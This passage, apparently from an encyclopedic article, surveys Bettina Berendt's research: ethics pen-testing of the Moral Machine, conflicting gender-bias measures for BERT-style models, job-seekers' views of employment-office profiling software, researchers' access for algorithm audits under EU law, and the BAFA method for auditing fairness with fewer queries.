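Berendt's remedy, ethics pen-testing, is adapted from computer security. In a penetration test, or pen test, the owner of a system authorises people to attack it and report its weaknesses. In ethics pen-testing, outsiders use the four questions to challenge a design's claim to do good. They should include representatives of the groups the design may affect. The tests are meant to improve the design, and no design can pass all of them.

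This adds an opponent, which ethics codes lack. A code sets goals, and designers often check their work against it with a list of questions. In *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous cars*, Berendt (2020) found that 121 of the 127 questions in a draft checklist by the European Commission's expert group on AI called for a yes or a no. Designers can easily tick "yes" when asked whether they have assessed the broader impact on society, but it is much harder to satisfy a critic who asks why anybody needs the system. Berendt still thinks checklists are useful reminders of common mistakes, and she acknowledges that nobody had tested whether they encourage box-ticking in this field.

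She admits that the comparison with security fails in one respect. Everyone involved in a security test agrees on what counts as a break-in, but an ethics tester may call a system broken because it neglects a goal that its designer never accepted. The test can expose such a disagreement but can't resolve it, and the designer can still ignore the result. Designers who heard about the idea also worried that testers would attack their good intentions.

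Berendt tried the method at four academic meetings between May and July 2019, with groups of 12 to about 40 people. The groups examined the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that had collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After a presentation of the results, Berendt asked her audiences to look for assumptions, gaps and flaws.

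She ended up with 27 remarks, three of them limitations that the experimenters had acknowledged. Thirteen concerned what the problem is, eight concerned who defines it, three concerned its dynamics and three concerned the role of knowledge. One person asked, "Why not public transport?" Another pointed out that programmers choose how certain a car must be before it treats an object as harmless, and that if they choose badly, the car can mistake a person for a plastic bag and kill them.

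Somebody else asked why anyone should make such decisions about human life at all. Berendt connects this question to a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that this would violate the passengers' human dignity. If the same principle applies to cars, a majority vote for sacrificing the few can't settle how to program them in Germany, even if millions of people take part.

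The discussions were evidently good, but they are weak evidence for the method. Berendt counts it as a success that the remarks fit her four questions, but she sorted them herself, and almost any objection fits under "What is the problem?" She had no comparison group that used a checklist or was simply asked for criticism. Nearly all the comments came from men, even in the two gender-balanced groups. Above all, she did not follow any designers to see whether they improved something in response, which is the purpose of ethics pen-testing.

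Berendt later used the Moral Machine in an AI ethics course, which she describes in *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous vehicles* (2021). The course aimed to train students to "ask and probe" whenever someone presents them with an ethical problem, including whether the problem needs AI. In their presentations, the students tended to list pros and cons and less often questioned assumptions or took arguments apart. One explanation she considers is that they hesitated to challenge authority. Company testers might hesitate for the same reason, especially if their jobs depend on the people whose design they are supposed to attack.

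## What has she done at TU Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute since 2019?

Berendt holds the chair for Internet and Society in TU Berlin's Faculty IV (electrical engineering and computer science). She heads the department of the same name and is a member of the Institute for Telecommunication Systems. She is also a visiting professor in her former research group at KU Leuven, and many of her papers since 2019 have authors in both Berlin and Leuven.

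The Weizenbaum Institute has sixteen research groups, whose subjects range from online news to working with AI. The consortium behind it includes Berlin's universities, the University of Potsdam and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. An organisation chart from the Weizenbaum Institute (2025) shows Berendt on the board of directors with Friesike, Hauswirth, Krasnova, Krzywdzinski, Neuberger and Zech. A separate managing board runs the institute, and it includes three of the seven directors, but not Berendt.

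According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt was principal investigator of two of its groups until September 2022, "Responsibility and the Internet of Things" and "Criticality of AI-based Systems". Since then she has been principal investigator of one, "Data, Algorithmic Systems and Ethics", which is TU Berlin's group in the consortium. The chart lists Milagros Miceli with her. In January 2026 Berendt was still publishing under her affiliations with TU Berlin, the Weizenbaum Institute and KU Leuven.

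### Why measures of bias disagree

In 2020 Berendt, Pieter Delobelle and Thomas Winters presented RobBERT, a Dutch language model in the family of BERT, which Google released in 2018. RobBERT is pretrained, meaning that its makers first train it on large amounts of text and then adapt it to particular tasks. dblp also lists a smaller version, RobBERTje, and a 2022 update to keep up with changes in Dutch.

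Models of this kind learn by filling gaps in sentences. They pick up which words tend to occur together, and so learn stereotypes as well as grammar. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "___ is a doctor", where BERT assigned "he" a probability of 0.615.

Whether that number shows bias depends on the measure. A common one, the log probability bias score, corrects for how often the model would say "he" anyway:

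*score = log( P(he | doctor) ÷ P(he | no profession given) )*

Suppose the model fills the gap with "he" 60% of the time when the sentence gives no profession. Then the score is log(0.615 ÷ 0.60), which is close to zero, so the model seems to have no stereotype about doctors. RobBERT's makers expected pronouns and professions to go together, because Dutch has different nouns for men and women in many jobs, and they did not count this as bias. They did count a general preference for male pronouns, which the first measure subtracts, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

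Berendt and Delobelle worked on this problem with Ewoenam Tokpo and Toon Calders of the University of Antwerp, and they published a revised version of their comparison at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2022. They reasoned that if two measures both capture gender bias, they should rank the same material in the same order. To test this, they took lists of stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions from US labour statistics, drew 20 random subsets of ten from each list, and checked whether different measures gave the same subsets worse scores.

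Many measures place a word in a sentence that is supposed to add no meaning of its own, such as "This is the …", so that the result reflects only the word. Delobelle and colleagues compared nine of these supposedly empty sentences and two controls with obvious content, one of them about an engineer. Scores from some of the empty sentences barely correlated, or even correlated negatively. Scores from "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slight negative correlation, although the two sentences contain the same words. The researchers also measured how far each sentence shifted the model's predictions from those for "This is the …". The shift was between 0.56 and 2.57 nats (a unit of information) for the other empty sentences and about 5 for the two controls, which suggests that the empty sentences added less meaning than the controls but more than researchers had assumed.

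BERT turns text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent it, and researchers also have to choose which embedding to measure. A popular choice was the embedding of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text, but scores based on it agreed poorly with scores from other embeddings. Using the embedding of the word under study gave steadier results.

The last comparison matters most in practice. A model may have bias before anyone adapts it to a task, and the adaptation may add more. Delobelle and colleagues adapted five models to guess people's occupations from short biographies, tested them for unequal treatment of men and women, and compared the results with bias scores for the models themselves. One embedding-based measure correlated strongly with the unequal treatment, while CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set of paired sentences, correlated less strongly.

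The comparison covers only five models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the comparison can't establish which measure to trust. The researchers' advice is also slightly inconsistent, since they recommend avoiding measures based on embeddings but make an exception for the one that did well. Their main recommendation, to test the finished application on the task it will perform, doesn't depend on that exception.

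The models in the study are now outdated, and its experiments covered only binary gender and professions, so its correlations can't be applied to current chatbots. The recommendation and the warning that a harmless change of wording can change a bias score have held up better. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) still cites the comparison. Berendt, Delobelle, Tokpo and Calders returned to the subject in 2023, examining how far removing gender bias from a model itself also reduces bias in text classification.

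KU Leuven also belonged to NoBIAS, short for "Artificial Intelligence without Bias", an EU network that trained doctoral researchers. Its partners included the University of Pisa, where discrimination-aware data mining began, and the German credit agency SCHUFA. NoBIAS's *Publications* page lists a paper on fairness in machine learning by Berendt, Kristen Scott of KU Leuven and four others. In 2023 Scott and Berendt published a study of accuracy and fairness in decision trees with José Álvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri, one of the Pisa pioneers.

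### Asking the unemployed

Berendt's other large project with Scott concerned software that employment offices use to assess the unemployed. The title of the first paper, *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, 2021), expressed scepticism. For *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (2022), Scott, joint first author Sonja Mei Wang of TU Berlin, and colleagues including Miceli and Delobelle asked job-seekers what they wanted.

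Several countries had tried such software by then, with mixed results. The Dutch Work Profiler uses an online questionnaire to predict whether somebody will find work within twelve months, and the office decides whom to invite to a personal appointment based on that prediction. Austria built AMAS, which sorted people by their prospects and indicated whether they should receive money for retraining. The country's data protection authority blocked its national launch, and the case was still in court in May 2022. In Poland, which used profiling software from 2014 to 2019, staff could overrule the computer but accepted its profile in 99.4% of cases. The software recorded every time they overruled it, and some staff feared that their managers were watching.

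Scott and colleagues held two workshops. The first, a five-hour online meeting in May 2021, brought together academics, developers, public officials and civil-society groups. Participants generally preferred the Dutch system to the Austrian one, partly because it used data collected for the purpose and gave counsellors a score for each obstacle instead of a single verdict. Some objected that both systems judged individuals and ignored the state of the local job market. An experienced job counsellor disagreed that a counsellor's job consists of deciding who qualifies for help.

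Because nobody at that meeting spoke as a job-seeker, the researchers met 13 unemployed migrants, most of them with refugee status, in Berlin in October 2021. The participants came from ten countries, were aged 27 to 57, and received €25 each. They discussed their experiences at the employment office, drew missing services onto screenshots of its website, and reviewed a translation of the Dutch questionnaire.

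Participants repeatedly asked for contact with a human being, real guidance, and recognition as a whole person. Some spoke warmly of counsellors who had created opportunities for them. Others had encountered rudeness, and one woman had to stand outside the room during her appointment. Another had a university degree, but the office offered her supermarket jobs. Participants found forms and websites frustrating, mainly because of the German, and disliked the Dutch questionnaire for the same reason.

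They were less hostile to profiling than its academic critics. Most accepted it if the result would help them find their way, and several thought an assessment could motivate them. One said that a positive evaluation would give "strong energy", while another expected a low score to be demotivating. But they opposed using the result to pressure them or refuse them support. Many had assumed that the score would work like the skills assessments they already knew, and had not thought of it as a way to ration money.

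The sample probably makes the office look better than it is. The researchers recruited the participants from an 18-month training course that the employment office was paying for, so all 13 had already persuaded it to fund them. Migrants whose applications had failed might have spoken less favourably of their counsellors. Thirteen people also can't represent the unemployed, and the researchers deliberately chose a group that rarely has a say in such systems.

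Scott and colleagues conclude that small improvements to the software won't be enough, because the problem is the office's role as a gatekeeper of scarce resources. A serious objection comes from comparative studies, cited in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers did. If money for training is limited, somebody has to decide who gets it, and a less accurate decision may also be less fair. People at the first workshop argued that comparing accuracy measures only the counsellor's predictions and leaves out the rest of the job, such as noticing signs of domestic violence that no database contains. That is a good reason to keep counsellors, but it doesn't show that they should make the predictions unaided.

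Germany's employment offices still relied on caseworkers for profiling in early 2026. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* adopts two of the job-seekers' demands as criteria for judging profiling systems, that people can understand the output and that they can act on it. Berendt's group also turned to tools for job-seekers themselves. In 2023, Wang, Scott, Margarita Artemenko, Miceli and Berendt published "We try to empower them", on future technologies to support migrants looking for work. The same year, Delobelle, Wang and Berendt presented ResumeTailor, a tool for improving a CV.

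### Who should be allowed to audit?

Researchers who examined the Austrian algorithm had to work from its documentation. This is a common problem in algorithm audits, which are systematic tests of automated systems for harmful or unlawful behaviour, because outsiders mostly depend on what a company or public authority chooses to show them. Berendt therefore wrote about access with David Hartmann of TU Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute. Their co-authors were José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, who works on internet policy in Brasília and Bonn, and Chiara Streitbörger of Berlin's highest regional court.

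*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) examines two EU laws. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and it gives vetted researchers access to data. The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be assessed before they enter the market, but providers can often do this themselves, and the act gives researchers and civil society no comparable right of access.

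The four researchers argue that a company auditing its own system has an obvious interest in the result, and that a consultancy is more independent but may want to keep its client. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups, they say, have no contract to lose and look for harm, whereas an official conformity check only tests whether a system meets the specification. They cite Rotterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, which frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters. They call for changes to the AI Act that would give outsiders access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want the Digital Services Act to give access to journalists and campaign groups as well as vetted researchers.

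The Digital Services Act already gives outsiders access, but Hartmann and colleagues consider this insufficient, partly because other scholars have warned of "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power against its auditors. Companies will object that training data can contain personal information and that a model is a trade secret. Vetting auditors is one answer, but it gets harder when they include newsrooms and small charities as well as universities. Campaign groups usually need no accreditation to carry out an audit, and a careless audit could discredit a decent system or clear a bad one. Publishing the method would let others check it, though they would often need the same access.

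Hartmann and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that black-box access, which lets outsiders put questions to a system and study its answers, is also not enough. But for many commercial systems it is the only access an auditor can get, and Hartmann and Berendt's next project was about how to make the best use of it.

### Fairness audits with fewer queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), a method for auditing commercial models with far fewer questions. Each question costs money, and a reliable audit may otherwise take thousands. Berendt and Delobelle are among the paper's six authors.

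The method is for models that give each text a score, for example for how hateful a comment is. To see how well such a model works for one group, the researchers use a quantity called AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Unfairness is the difference between two groups:

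*gap = AUC(group A) − AUC(group B)*

If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.76 for comments about women, the gap is 0.14. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and already knows which are hateful and which group each concerns, but doesn't yet know the model's scores. The audit then runs in rounds:

1. The auditor sends the model a small, balanced set of texts and records the scores.
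2. A program trains two small stand-in models, both of which have to reproduce those scores closely. One makes the gap as large as it can, the other as small as it can. The true gap should lie between them.
3. The program finds the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and the auditor sends those to the real model next.
4. The new scores rule out some of the extreme possibilities, so the two estimates move closer together. The audit stops when half the distance between them is below the error the auditor will accept.

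If the stand-ins end at 0.11 and 0.15, the auditor reports a gap of 0.13, give or take 0.02.

Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two models. One was a hate-speech detector they had deliberately made unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer occupations from about 50,000 biographies in the collection used by the 2021 study of bias measures. Its gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries needed for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a target. Stratified sampling, the ordinary method, picks texts at random from each group.

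| Model | Target error | BAFA | Same bounds, texts not chosen by disagreement | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Unfair hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The largest reduction is 41-fold, from 5,956 queries with ordinary sampling to 144. It comes from the artificial case, and the figure of 5,956 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652. For the commercial model, the reduction at the same target is about fivefold. On the hate-speech detector, the two stand-ins alone cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and the clever choice of texts cut it by a further factor of three.

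For GPT-4.1-mini, the looser target is not a real test, because the true gap was at most about 0.045 and an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would already be within 0.05. BAFA did well on the stricter target, but for the first 100 to 120 queries its estimates were worse than those from ordinary sampling, probably because the small stand-ins resemble GPT-4.1-mini so little. For the same reason, the true gap fell outside the two bounds more often than it did with the hate-speech detector. Hartmann and colleagues advise auditors to treat the bounds in such cases as a working guide rather than a guarantee.

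The method needs fewer queries but more computing time, since it has to retrain the stand-ins in every round. The researchers admit that this conflicts with their aim of helping charities and journalists, who may not have the hardware. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which cites BAFA, examines more broadly what resources an audit requires.

BAFA also requires knowing the right answer for every text. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) avoids this by using demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a favourable result. An auditor can calculate it from the model's answers alone. The auditor then declares the model fair if the difference is within a set tolerance. But a model can have equal rates and still make more mistakes about one group. Hartmann and colleagues are also wary of a verdict of fair or unfair, because with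 few queries it can depend on where the threshold is set. They prefer to report the range of plausible gaps and declare a violation only if the whole range lies above the legal limit.

They don't think a small gap proves a system harmless, since it describes one measure on one set of texts at one moment. They also expect some companies to abuse methods like theirs by auditing only the measures they already do well on.
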